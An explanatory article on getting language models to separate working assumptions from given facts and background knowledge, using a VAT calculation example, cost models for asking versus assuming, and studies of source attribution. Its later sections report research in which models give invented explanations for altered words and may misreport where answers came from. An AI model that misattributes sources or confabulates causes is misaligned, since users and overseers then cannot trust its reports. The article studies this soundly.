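# Training language models to mark working assumptions separately from established facts

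## Assumptions, given facts and background knowledge

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Marking working assumptions means showing, in a model's output, which claims rest on a source and which are premises the model adopted to proceed. Most useful answers contain both, because a request rarely settles everything the answer depends on and the model fills the gaps. It usually writes everything in the same tone. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, considers this uniform tone a deeper problem than any single confident error. From the wording alone, a reader cannot tell knowledge from a guess, or a fact the user typed five messages ago from one the model picked up in training.

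*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, already requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it still holds.

A small example shows what goes wrong without such a rule. A British shopkeeper gives an assistant a spreadsheet and asks for October's revenue without VAT, the value added tax that shops collect for the government. The row for October shows takings of £60,000. The assistant recalls that the standard rate of VAT is 20%, and it supposes that the takings include the tax. To take 20% VAT out of a price one divides by 1.2, as the government's guide *Charging VAT* explains. So the assistant works out

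60,000 ÷ 1.2 = 50,000

and replies that October revenue excluding VAT was £50,000. The arithmetic is fine. But if the shopkeeper had already taken the VAT out before filling in the spreadsheet, the right figure is £60,000, and the reply is £10,000 short. Nothing in it would prompt the shopkeeper to check.

### Where a model's claims come from

A language model draws on two sources of information. Its **parameters** are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Its **context** is the text available to it as it writes: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool outputs.

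Developers first train a model to predict text, and then train it further to produce text that people find useful. **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the model's parameters towards a desired behaviour. In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An **agent** is a model that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet program. Researchers who have too many outputs to read often use a second model to grade them. This **model used as judge** can miss the same errors as the model it grades.

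The example contains four kinds of claim. A *given fact* is stated in the context, which includes the request, documents and tool output. *Background knowledge* is something the model learned in training and that the context doesn't state. A *working assumption* is a premise the model adopted in order to proceed, which the context didn't supply and which could reasonably have been different. An *inference* is a conclusion the model drew from other claims.

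| Kind of claim | In the example | Where did it come from? | What would overturn it? | What depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given fact | October takings were £60,000 | The spreadsheet | Till records that disagree | The amount to divide |
| Background knowledge | The standard rate is 20% | Training | The current official rate | The divisor, 1.2 |
| Working assumption | The takings include VAT | The assistant, which needed a premise | A word from the shopkeeper | Whether to divide at all |
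| Inference | Revenue without VAT was £50,000 | The three claims above | An error in any of them | Whatever the shopkeeper does with the figure |

A claim's kind depends on where it came from. Asking what would overturn the claim is more practical, because the reader then knows where to check it. The reader can go back to a document to check a doubtful given fact, but usually has to ask somebody about a doubtful assumption. The last column shows how far an error would spread. An inference is no more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on, so the £50,000 figure is only as reliable as the guess about VAT, even though it also uses a spreadsheet entry and an official tax rate.

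A claim can change category without changing its wording. The 20% rate becomes a given fact if the assistant looks it up on the government's website, and the assumption that the takings include VAT becomes one if the shopkeeper confirms it. A classifier that reads only the sentence will therefore miss the difference. The software in Cochinescu's prototype instead records where each claim came from and tags it as recalled from the parameters, retrieved, inferred, or told by the user. Cochinescu concedes that the line between recalled and inferred is ambiguous. The prototype also has no tag for a premise the model adopted only because it needed one, which is the kind of claim that caused the problem in the shop example.

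A *mark* is any wording or data field that shows whether a claim is an assumption, a given fact or background knowledge. An unmarked assumption that affects the output is a *silent assumption*.

### A three-part definition of an implicit assumption

The most exact definition comes from software engineering. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a system that lists the assumptions built into code a model has written, calls a proposition an implicit assumption of a prompt and the resulting code if it meets three conditions:

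1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it holds.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

Here, two versions of a program are "meaningfully different" if they visibly behave differently on at least one input that the prompt allows. In one of Wu's examples, the prompt asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The model's seven-line program returned the positions of the numbers in the list, but the request could also mean returning the numbers themselves, which a programmer might have expected.

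The definition also applies to the shop example if "output" replaces "code". Neither the request nor the spreadsheet states that the takings include VAT, but the assistant's division by 1.2 makes sense only if they do. Takings that exclude VAT would fit the request just as well and give £60,000. By contrast, choosing to divide by 1.2 rather than multiply by five-sixths fails the third condition, because both give the same answer.

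By the same definition, the assistant also assumed that every sale was standard-rated. Books, newspapers and children's clothes are zero-rated, according to the government's page *How much VAT you must charge*, so a shop that sold only these would have £60,000 of revenue with no VAT in it. Many shops sell a mixture, and *Retail schemes (VAT Notice 727)*, guidance from the tax authority HMRC, sets out several methods for splitting takings between rates. If 60% of the takings were standard-rated and 40% zero-rated, revenue excluding VAT would be £36,000 ÷ 1.2 + £24,000, or £54,000. The assistant also assumed that the shop is registered for VAT, since an unregistered business charges none, though this is hardly in doubt at this turnover. A reply that disclosed only the assumption that takings include VAT could still give the shopkeeper a wrong figure, without warning, if some of the goods are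 zero-rated.

Outside code, the definition is a little too wide. Read literally, all three conditions apply to the 20% standard rate, because nobody stated it, the calculation relies on it, and the request as worded does not rule out another rate. But the law fixes the standard rate and the model learned it, so it is background knowledge. The definition of a working assumption therefore also requires that it could reasonably have been otherwise. "This shop's goods are standard-rated" meets that requirement, so it is an assumption.

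The conditions also include trivial choices. For example, the request doesn't specify whether to write £50,000 or £50k, and the choice changes the output, but no shopkeeper would care. A *material assumption* is one whose reversal would change the answer or the action in a way the user cares about. The guess about VAT is material because reversing it would change the answer by £10,000.

### Source and confidence

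None of these kinds implies a level of certainty. A given fact can be false: the shopkeeper may have typed £60,000 for £66,000.

Background knowledge goes out of date. The standard UK VAT rate was 17.5% until 4 January 2011, according to the government's page *VAT rates*. Under the measure described in HMRC's *Temporary zero rate of VAT in Great Britain for domestic electricity* (2026), VAT on household electricity in Great Britain fell from 5% to zero for the period 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027, while Northern Ireland stayed at 5%. On 28 October the Chancellor extended the cut to July 2027, according to Xinhua's *British Chancellor pledges to reduce household energy costs in Budget 2026* (2026). A model whose training text ended in June 2026 would recall the wrong rate, and one whose text ended in early October could recall the right rate but the wrong end date.

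An assumption can be almost certain. Prices in British shops normally include VAT, with some exceptions, according to the government's page *Tax on shopping and services*, and HMRC's notice on retail schemes treats gross takings as including VAT. The assistant therefore made a good guess about this spreadsheet, but it was still an assumption.

"Established" has to mean that a claim has an identifiable source that a reader can check, not that the claim is true. If the mark meant that a claim was true, it would be only as reliable as the model's own beliefs. Reporting where a claim came from is more modest and easier to verify. For example, an assistant given a spreadsheet of a shop's October sales can't check what the shop actually sold, but anyone can check whether a figure is in the spreadsheet.

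Background knowledge meets this standard less well than a given fact does. The 20% rate has a public source, but the assistant did not consult it, and models sometimes "recall" things that no source supports. The assistant should therefore say that the figure comes from memory, so that the reader can look it up. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter approach in which software attaches each claim's source as structured data, because a model can make up a written label as easily as the claim itself. The paper acknowledges that this data can also be false, but a program can use it to check whether the source supports the claim.

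*PAGR* (2026), a design for systems that answer from retrieved documents, has a rule that keeps a statement's source separate from confidence in it. A statement is "base" if source evidence directly supports it, "derived" if it follows from base statements by permitted rules and comes with a proof, and a "hypothesis" otherwise. Neither a numerical score nor a language model's assertion can promote a hypothesis. Under this rule, even if an assistant is 99% sure that the takings include VAT, that remains a hypothesis until the shopkeeper answers.

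The word "probably" is a poor substitute for a mark because it conveys doubt without showing where the claim came from. Cochinescu's prototype puts a confident inference and a confidently held statement from the user in the same wording category, so the reader can't see a distinction that the software had kept. Models also hedge for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured "performed" hesitancy, meaning expressions of doubt without genuine grounds, and found about twice the density in model-written text (0.114) as in either of two groups of human texts (0.057 and 0.058). *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions that fit the strength of the evidence, and found that their performance was limited and not robust.

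Some human languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. In Eastern Pomo, a language of California, the verb "burned" takes one suffix if the speaker felt the burn, another if the speaker saw signs of it, another for hearsay and another for direct knowledge. About a quarter of the world's languages have some grammar of this sort. English leaves it to optional words such as "reportedly".

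### Hard cases

**The user states a wrong premise.** Suppose the shopkeeper writes that VAT is 17.5% and asks the assistant to take it off. That rate has been out of date since 2011, but it is still a "given fact" by the definition, because the request states it. The term is awkward here, since it covers whatever the user states, true or not. The given fact now conflicts with the assistant's background knowledge. If the assistant uses the shopkeeper's rate, it gets about £51,064, and it should mark the rate as the shopkeeper's ("at the 17.5% you gave") and note that the standard rate is 20%. If it uses 20% without saying so, the shopkeeper will read £50,000 as the result at 17.5%, which is worse than using either rate openly. Sometimes the assistant cannot detect a wrong premise. If the shopkeeper says that the takings include VAT when they do not, the £50,000 is wrong, but the marking is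 still right.

Some assumptions are too ordinary to mention. The assistant also assumed that the amounts are in pounds, and people share a great many such premises. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (2020) examined properties that people take for granted in everyday things, such as what a ladder is made of, and found that even the models of that time captured them to a high degree. An answer that listed every such premise would bury the one about VAT. The word "reasonably" therefore matters, because it limits the list to premises that a sensible person sending this spreadsheet might not have shared. Such a person is unlikely to have meant a different currency in a British shop's accounts, but could have meant figures without VAT. A business that accounts for VAT in the normal way has to identify the tax-exclusive value of each sale and produce periodic totals, as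 HMRC's notice on retail schemes explains, so this shopkeeper may well have copied from a column of figures without VAT. People can disagree about borderline cases, and what seems ordinary depends on the reader. An American, used to shops that add sales tax at the till, might have assumed that the figures excluded tax.

Suppose an assistant opens a spreadsheet with a tool, overlooks "ex VAT" in the column heading "Takings ex VAT", and reports that the spreadsheet gives takings including VAT. This claim is a false attribution. It is not a given fact, because nothing in the context states it, or a working assumption, because there was no gap to fill. The assistant will mark the claim as given because it misread the heading, so marking alone cannot catch the error.

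*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools keeps a signed receipt of what each tool returned. The model cannot forge the receipt, and a checker compares the model's claims against it. Basu distinguishes misreporting a value from presenting an inference as a tool's output. A model makes the second error if, for example, it presents Alice's worry about a deadline as something the tool returned, when the tool returned only her emails.

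Now suppose the heading is just "Takings". HMRC's *VRS4050*, an internal manual, warns that "daily gross takings" can mislead, because for retail schemes it means the sales made that day rather than the cash received. An assistant that chooses one meaning for an ambiguous heading has read the spreadsheet correctly but made an assumption, and marking the assumption lets the shopkeeper correct it. If the heading did include "ex VAT" and the assistant missed it, someone has to go back to the spreadsheet.

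## Deciding whether to ask, assume openly or stop, and how to word it

An assistant that notices it doesn't know whether the shop's takings include VAT has five ways to respond:

| Response | What the shopkeeper reads |
|---|---|
| Assume silently | October revenue excluding VAT was £50,000. |
| Assume and say so | October revenue excluding VAT was £50,000, assuming the takings include 20% VAT. |
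| Give a conditional answer | £50,000 if the takings include 20% VAT, £60,000 if they don't. |
| Ask | Do the takings in this spreadsheet include VAT? |
| Decline | I can't give a figure, because the spreadsheet doesn't show whether takings include VAT. |

If the guess is right, the silent reply is the best of these, because it is short and leaves the shopkeeper nothing to do. Every other reply takes some of their time. They have to read a stated assumption, and they have to answer a question before they get a figure.

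A conditional answer is right however the shopkeeper recorded the VAT, but it soon gets unwieldy. Each further yes-or-no unknown can double the number of cases, so three can produce eight different answers. A formula is easier to manage, such as the standard-rated takings divided by 1.2, plus the zero-rated takings. Neither form helps an agent filling in the shop's VAT return, because it must enter one number in each box.

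The assistant should decline when no reasonable assumption would fill the gap. If the spreadsheet had no row for October, the assistant should report that the row is missing. The shopkeeper asked what the shop took that month, and averaging September and November would only give an estimate. Declining makes little sense in the VAT case, because the shopkeeper almost certainly knows the answer and the assistant can just ask.

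### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) told its models to respond to an unclear request with "a robust answer or a safe guess" where they can, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "as appropriate". A robust answer is presumably one that works under several readings of the request, like the conditional answer about VAT. OpenAI also told the models to assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. An assistant following that rule wouldn't ask the shopkeeper whether the amounts are in pounds.

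Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier version of the Spec. Guidelines are the Spec's weakest level of instruction, and context alone can override them. A developer whose software expects only a number might therefore switch off the note about VAT without meaning to. Giving the model a separate field for its assumptions would avoid that.

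OpenAI's rules for agents are stricter. Before a complex task, the agent and the user should agree on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts (money spent, emails sent, files deleted) and the points at which the agent must pause. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to book everything. In the recommended answer, the assistant lists the flights and hotel nights, adds "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", proposes a budget of $4,000 and waits for approval. The assistant could have reported the same assumptions after booking, but stating them first lets the user change them at no cost.

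In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The model answer offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any that were wrongly chosen, though the agent is no more likely to choose correctly. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since people who confirm everything learn to approve without looking.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new passage on context, under which a model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that normally pays bills automatically should check with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

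The revision also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to user level, where an explicit instruction can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but notes that it may make no practical difference given what users could already do. One related rule stayed at root level. It requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance how a model should act on the working assumption that it is only in a simulation. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects.

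Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, though it relies more on judgement and explained reasons than on levels of authority. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, so Claude should look for ways round the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else meanwhile, or making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic asks for special caution just before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

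Models don't follow such rules reliably. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what current models do. In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the "mid-to-high 80s" percent. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behaviour, found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Both sets of results cover published rules of all kinds, so neither shows how often models follow rules about stating assumptions.

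The rules also leave much undefined. "As appropriate" does not specify how doubtful a premise must be before a model should mention it, or how much harm justifies an interruption. OpenAI describes its guidance on side effects as a list of considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. Putting rough numbers on that balance shows when it is best to ask, assume openly or stop.

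### The rule as expected cost

This example uses invented numbers. The probability that the assumption is wrong is p, and every loss is measured in minutes of the user's time.

- A silent assumption costs nothing if it is right and 60 minutes if it is wrong, because the user finds the error late and has to redo work that relied on it.
- A stated assumption costs 1 minute to read. If it is wrong, the user notices 80% of the time and spends 10 minutes on the repair. The other 20% of the time the error goes through and costs the full 60.
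- A question costs 8 minutes, including the interruption, and the user's answer removes the error.

The expected loss from a silent assumption is 60p minutes. If the assumption is stated, an error wastes an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 minutes, so the expected loss is 1 + 20p minutes. Asking takes 8 minutes whatever p is.

| Chance the assumption is wrong | Assume silently | Assume and say so | Ask |
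|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 10% | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 30 | 11 | 8 |

The assistant should answer and state its assumption when the chance of error, p, is between 2.5% and 35%. Stating the assumption is better than leaving it unstated when 1 + 20p < 60p, which means p > 0.025. Asking is better than stating the assumption when 8 < 1 + 20p, which means p > 0.35.

Suppose one in ten spreadsheets like the shopkeeper's holds figures without VAT. The assistant should reply with £50,000 and state its assumption that the figures include VAT, for an expected loss of 3 minutes. If the spreadsheet also had a column headed "VAT", the takings could easily include or exclude it, and with the odds near even it would be better to ask.

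An assistant that could only stay silent or ask would have to ask whenever p exceeded 0.13, the point where 60p passes 8. Stating assumptions therefore saves the user many questions as well as many errors.

If a conditional answer takes 2 minutes to read and the shopkeeper always picks the right case, the shopkeeper loses only those 2 minutes, whatever the value of p. This is better than asking at every p, and better than stating one assumption when p is above 0.05. The advantage disappears if there are several unknowns to combine or the shopkeeper doesn't know which case applies.

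### Actions that cannot be undone

Now suppose the assistant is an agent with access to the shop's bank account. A supplier's invoice arrives with new bank details, and the agent assumes they are genuine and pays it. If the details are fake, the money can't be recovered, and the loss is equivalent to 6,000 minutes of the shopkeeper's time.

If the agent pays without comment, the expected loss is 6,000p minutes, where p is the probability that the new bank details are false. If it pays and then reports "I assumed the new bank details were genuine", the expected loss is 1 + 6,000p minutes, because the shopkeeper spends a minute reading about a payment that nobody can reverse. The note may help to prevent a second payment, but it doesn't reduce the loss from this one. Asking still takes 8 minutes, so it is better than paying when p is above 8 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.0013. Even an agent that is 99%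 sure of the details should ask, because paying would save 8 minutes but lose an expected 60.

Marking an assumption before acting on it does help. The agent could announce that it will pay the new account at five o'clock unless the shopkeeper objects. If the shopkeeper again catches 80% of errors, at 10 minutes each, the expected loss is 1 + 1,208p minutes, which is less than the loss from asking when p is below about 0.006. But the agent would be treating silence as consent, and a shopkeeper who is away from the desk all afternoon won't catch any errors.

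The calculation depends on the model's own estimate of p, and models can be overconfident. This matters less when the work is reversible. If an assistant puts the chance of error at 5% when it is really 50%, it will state the assumption instead of asking, which takes up 11 minutes instead of 8. For the bank payment, the right choice depends on whether the chance of error is above or below roughly one in a thousand, and probably no model or person can judge a one-off case that precisely. A fixed rule for a class of actions, such as always asking when bank details change, avoids the need to estimate.

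The 8-minute figure can be wrong too. A question causes little delay while the user is typing, but at 2 a.m. it can hold up an overnight job until morning. Anthropic suggests that Claude carry on with other work while it waits, which would reduce the time lost.

### Methods that calculate the value of a question

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have used the term **value of information** for how much the answer to a question would improve what the asker does next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure called REVOIR, which a language model can carry out at the time of the request without further training.

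REVOIR first has a language model propose several hypotheses about what the user wants and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The model then drafts possible actions, and a scoring model rates how well each would serve the user under each hypothesis. To value a question, REVOIR samples a hypothesis according to the weights, simulates the answer a user with that intent would give, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be. It averages over many simulations and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering. The assistant asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

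With the shop's numbers, this reduces to the rule above. An answer about VAT would save an expected 60p minutes compared with a silent guess, so the question is worth asking if that exceeds the 8-minute penalty for asking. REVOIR adds a way to estimate these quantities when nobody has supplied them, and it lets the developer or user set the penalty.

Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a question may be irrelevant to the task. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the shopkeeper prefers £50,000 or £50k, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the takings exclude VAT. Asking about the format would yield one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can, while asking about VAT would yield only 0.47 bits. A method that maximises information would therefore ask about the format, although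 only the VAT question could change the answer by £10,000.

On ADAPT, a set of household tasks in which the assistant must find out a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by around six percentage points. General-purpose reasoning models did not work out for themselves when to ask, and asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave them more room to reason. In all these tests a language model played the user, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the questions.

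They also tested a version of a question-answering task in which the user could easily correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then often showed no benefit from asking rather than answering and waiting for the correction. Similarly, with the shop's numbers, if the shopkeeper caught every wrong assumption, stating one would cost 1 + 10p, and asking would be worthwhile only above p = 0.7.

But users can correct an error only if they notice it. The simulated user could compare the answer with the intended meaning. A shopkeeper who reads "£50,000" has nothing to compare it with. If the answer adds "assuming the takings include 20% VAT", the shopkeeper can tell if that assumption is wrong. Letting users correct an assistant afterwards is therefore a good substitute for asking only if the assistant states what it assumed.

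### Which assumptions to mention and where

The assistant made at least four assumptions about the shop, including the VAT treatment and the currency, but a short reply has room to state only one or two.

The US intelligence directive *ICD 203* has a usable test for choosing among them. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or when it bridges a key gap in the information. They must also explain how the judgement would change if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change it. The assumption that the takings include VAT meets both conditions, because the whole calculation rests on it and the spreadsheet doesn't settle it. The currency is just as much a linchpin, but it isn't a gap in the information.

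The expected-cost rule gives much the same result, and it explains why the list should differ from shop to shop. The assistant should mention the assumption that every sale was standard-rated when the shop is a grocer or a bookshop, where zero-rated goods may be most of the stock. For a shop that sells only furniture, the chance that this assumption is wrong is probably below 2.5%, so the assistant can leave it out.

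The directive requires the assistant to explain the consequences, so a good reply to the shopkeeper would be: "October revenue excluding VAT was £50,000. I've assumed the takings include 20% VAT; if they don't, the figure is £60,000." This states the assumption and gives the alternative result, so a shopkeeper who spots a mistake doesn't have to ask again. "Please note that figures may vary depending on VAT treatment" is about as long, but it could appear under any set of accounts and doesn't show which treatment the assistant chose.

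The model should mark an assumption beside the figure it affects. People copy numbers from replies into forms, and they are more likely to copy a qualification too if it is in the same sentence. In a long report, the model can state an assumption once at the top if it affects many figures, as long as those figures refer back to it.

*ICD 203* bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse how good the evidence is with how probable the event is. A similar separation helps with assumptions. "I've assumed the takings include VAT, as British shops' figures usually do" marks the premise as an assumption and gives the reason for it, while "probably" alone would do neither.

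### Making assumptions easy to correct

Assistants that write code to analyse data make many choices that the user never sees, such as how to treat blank cells or which of two date columns to use. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams, Drosos and colleagues (2024) studied 15 users of such a tool, who had serious trouble checking its results and steering it. The researchers then built two alternatives. One works through the analysis in steps and lists each step's assumptions beside the code. The other divides the whole job into three phases: assumptions about the input and output, a plan, and the code. In both, the user can edit the assumptions directly.

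Eighteen people tried both systems and an ordinary chat interface. They reported significantly more control with the two editable systems, and found it easier to intervene, correct and verify. The ratings are self-reported and come from a small group, and people can feel in control of an analysis that is wrong. But the ratings are good evidence that users will work with a list of assumptions when they can change an item on the spot. In a chat window, the nearest equivalent is a premise the user can overturn by typing a word or two, such as "ex VAT".

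Where the marks fall affects whether they help. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal, Fourney and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code completions from an AI system, with or without highlighting. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability gave no benefit over plain code. When the highlights instead showed the words that a separate prediction had identified as most likely to be edited, participants finished faster and made more targeted edits. A word can be improbable merely because there are several good ways to write the same thing, such as £50,000 and £50k. The successful highlights marked places where the user was likely to want something different, which is close to the definition of a material assumption.

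### Whether readers take any notice

The case for brief marks depends on people reading them, and the 80% catch rate in the example was invented. The closest large experiments are on expressions of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is a small reason to prefer "I've assumed" to "it may be assumed", although the experiment did not test statements of assumptions.

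General warnings work less well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people solve logic problems and estimate quantities from images, and tested several interventions, including a disclaimer about relying on the model and highlights on uncertain passages. The interventions made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also warier of correct advice, so they generally did not make people better at telling when to follow it. A disclaimer gives readers a reason to distrust the answer without telling them what to check. A stated assumption may avoid this problem. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that the takings do include VAT can accept the £50,000 with more confidence.

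A more recent experiment, also led by Kim, offers some support for marks that readers can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its 308 participants relied more on an answer when it included an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when those answers came with sources.

The strongest evidence that readers skip marks comes from medicine. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and doses, often many times a day. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible, but a doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may dismiss an important one too. An assistant that attached six assumptions to every reply would risk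 teaching its users to skip the important ones as well.

The expected-cost rule shows how much depends on this. If readers catch a fraction q of wrong assumptions, a stated assumption costs 1 + (60 − 50q)p, and the range in which stating is the best choice changes as follows:

| Share of wrong assumptions that readers catch | Stating beats silence above | Asking beats stating above |
|---|---|---|
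| 100% | p = 0.02 | p = 0.70 |
| 80% | p = 0.025 | p = 0.35 |
| 50% | p = 0.04 | p = 0.20 |
| 20% | p = 0.10 | p = 0.14 |

At a catch rate of 15%, no assumption is worth marking, and the assistant should either stay silent or ask. Each extra mark takes time to read, and if it leads the user to skim the others, it also lowers the catch rate, so marking is worthwhile in fewer cases. For most readers, one or two specific assumptions beside the answer should be more useful than a complete list below it.

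## Testing whether a model knows where a claim came from

A mark helps only if it is correct. An assistant that writes "your spreadsheet gives takings of £60,000" needs some way to tell a figure it read in the spreadsheet from one it remembered or made up. Researchers have mostly tested this ability one distinction at a time: whether a model can tell information in its context from information in its memory, its own words from the user's, or a user's belief from a fact.

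### Context or memory

The highest-scoring methods use the model's **activations**, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes for each word as it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a **probe**, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is copying a name from a passage or recalling it.

Training a probe requires examples in which the source of the model's answer is certain. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such examples called AttriWiki. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether a model could produce each name without seeing the passage. If any prompt worked, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model could only get it from memory. If none did, they left the name in, so the model could only get it from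 the passage, and deleted a different name so that both kinds of passage had something missing. Each passage ended with a cue like "The river is called" for the model to complete.

The researchers did this for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, collecting roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each. Their main probe combined activations from all of a model's layers at the first word-piece of its answer. On articles left out of its training data, the probe had a macro-F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect and guessing between two categories gives about 0.5. Activations from the end of the name gave 0.94 to 0.96.

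Some of that score may come from the subject matter. Models tend to know famous names and not obscure ones, and passages about the two read differently. A classifier given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. Brink and colleagues therefore tried to make the probe fail. When they paired questions the model could already answer with unrelated paragraphs, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a document. But when the unrelated paragraph contained the answer word for word, the probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance.

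A probe like this could warn users when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model used an irrelevant paragraph instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it used its memory instead of the paragraph it needed. However, the model still made many errors when it used the right source. Each model also needs its own probe, and the method works less well when the answer contains no clear name.

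Another problem for marking assumptions is that the probe has only two categories, and an assumption may fit neither. "The takings include VAT" is not in the shopkeeper's spreadsheet, and the assistant cannot have learned it in training, because it concerns one shop's accounts. A probe of this kind would still have to assign it to one of the two categories.

### Whether the model can report the source

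A probe is a separate program that researchers train to detect information in a model's activations. That information may play no part in what the model writes. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can predict from a model's activations which source it will follow, and can change its answer by altering them, without showing that the unaltered model relies on that signal.

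*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models report changes made to their own output. While 19 open models answered factual questions, software replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The text that followed became harder for all 19 models to predict, so the change had registered somewhere in the computation, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. For some models, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but these replies usually attributed it to a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question.

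This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem, because odd text is hard to predict no matter who wrote it, and nobody asked the models what had happened. The false explanations are more worrying because an assistant that invents a cause for a strange word might also invent a source for a figure.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by asking four open models where their answers came from. Each model received a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. It was told to follow a relevant document even if the document was wrong, and then to say whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge. If the document gave the capital as Tokyo, the model was supposed to answer "Tokyo" and name the document as its source. If the document was about snow, it was supposed to answer "Paris"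 and name its own knowledge. In nearly every condition, 92% to 100% of runs went as expected. The smallest model managed only 81% to 82% with irrelevant documents, mainly because it sometimes refused to answer.

Afendulev and colleagues then investigated what the report depended on. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Deleting the document from this cache after the model had answered, or swapping in a different document, never changed the report. But when the researchers replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same words but a different document, the report matched the other run every time. The model was evidently using something left over from answering, rather than rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer.

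That is encouraging because it ties the report to what happened earlier. But the report could still be false, since the leftover trace may show only that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this question open and caution that they have not established how accurate such reports are in general. The trace is also absent from the written answer, so a second assistant that receives only that text can't consult it.

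*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence in Anthropic's Claude models. When researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, the model later said the word was an accident. When they also planted a representation of that word in the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Such a report can therefore be wrong when the internal record it relies on is wrong.

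### When a document repeats what the model knows

Suppose the shopkeeper attaches the government's page on VAT rates, and the assistant writes that the standard rate is 20%. It would have written the same without the page, so it is unclear whether the figure came from the page or from memory.

Many attribution methods test this by removing part of the context and measuring how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Removing the VAT page here hardly changes that likelihood, so the page scores near zero, as an unrelated page about parking permits would.

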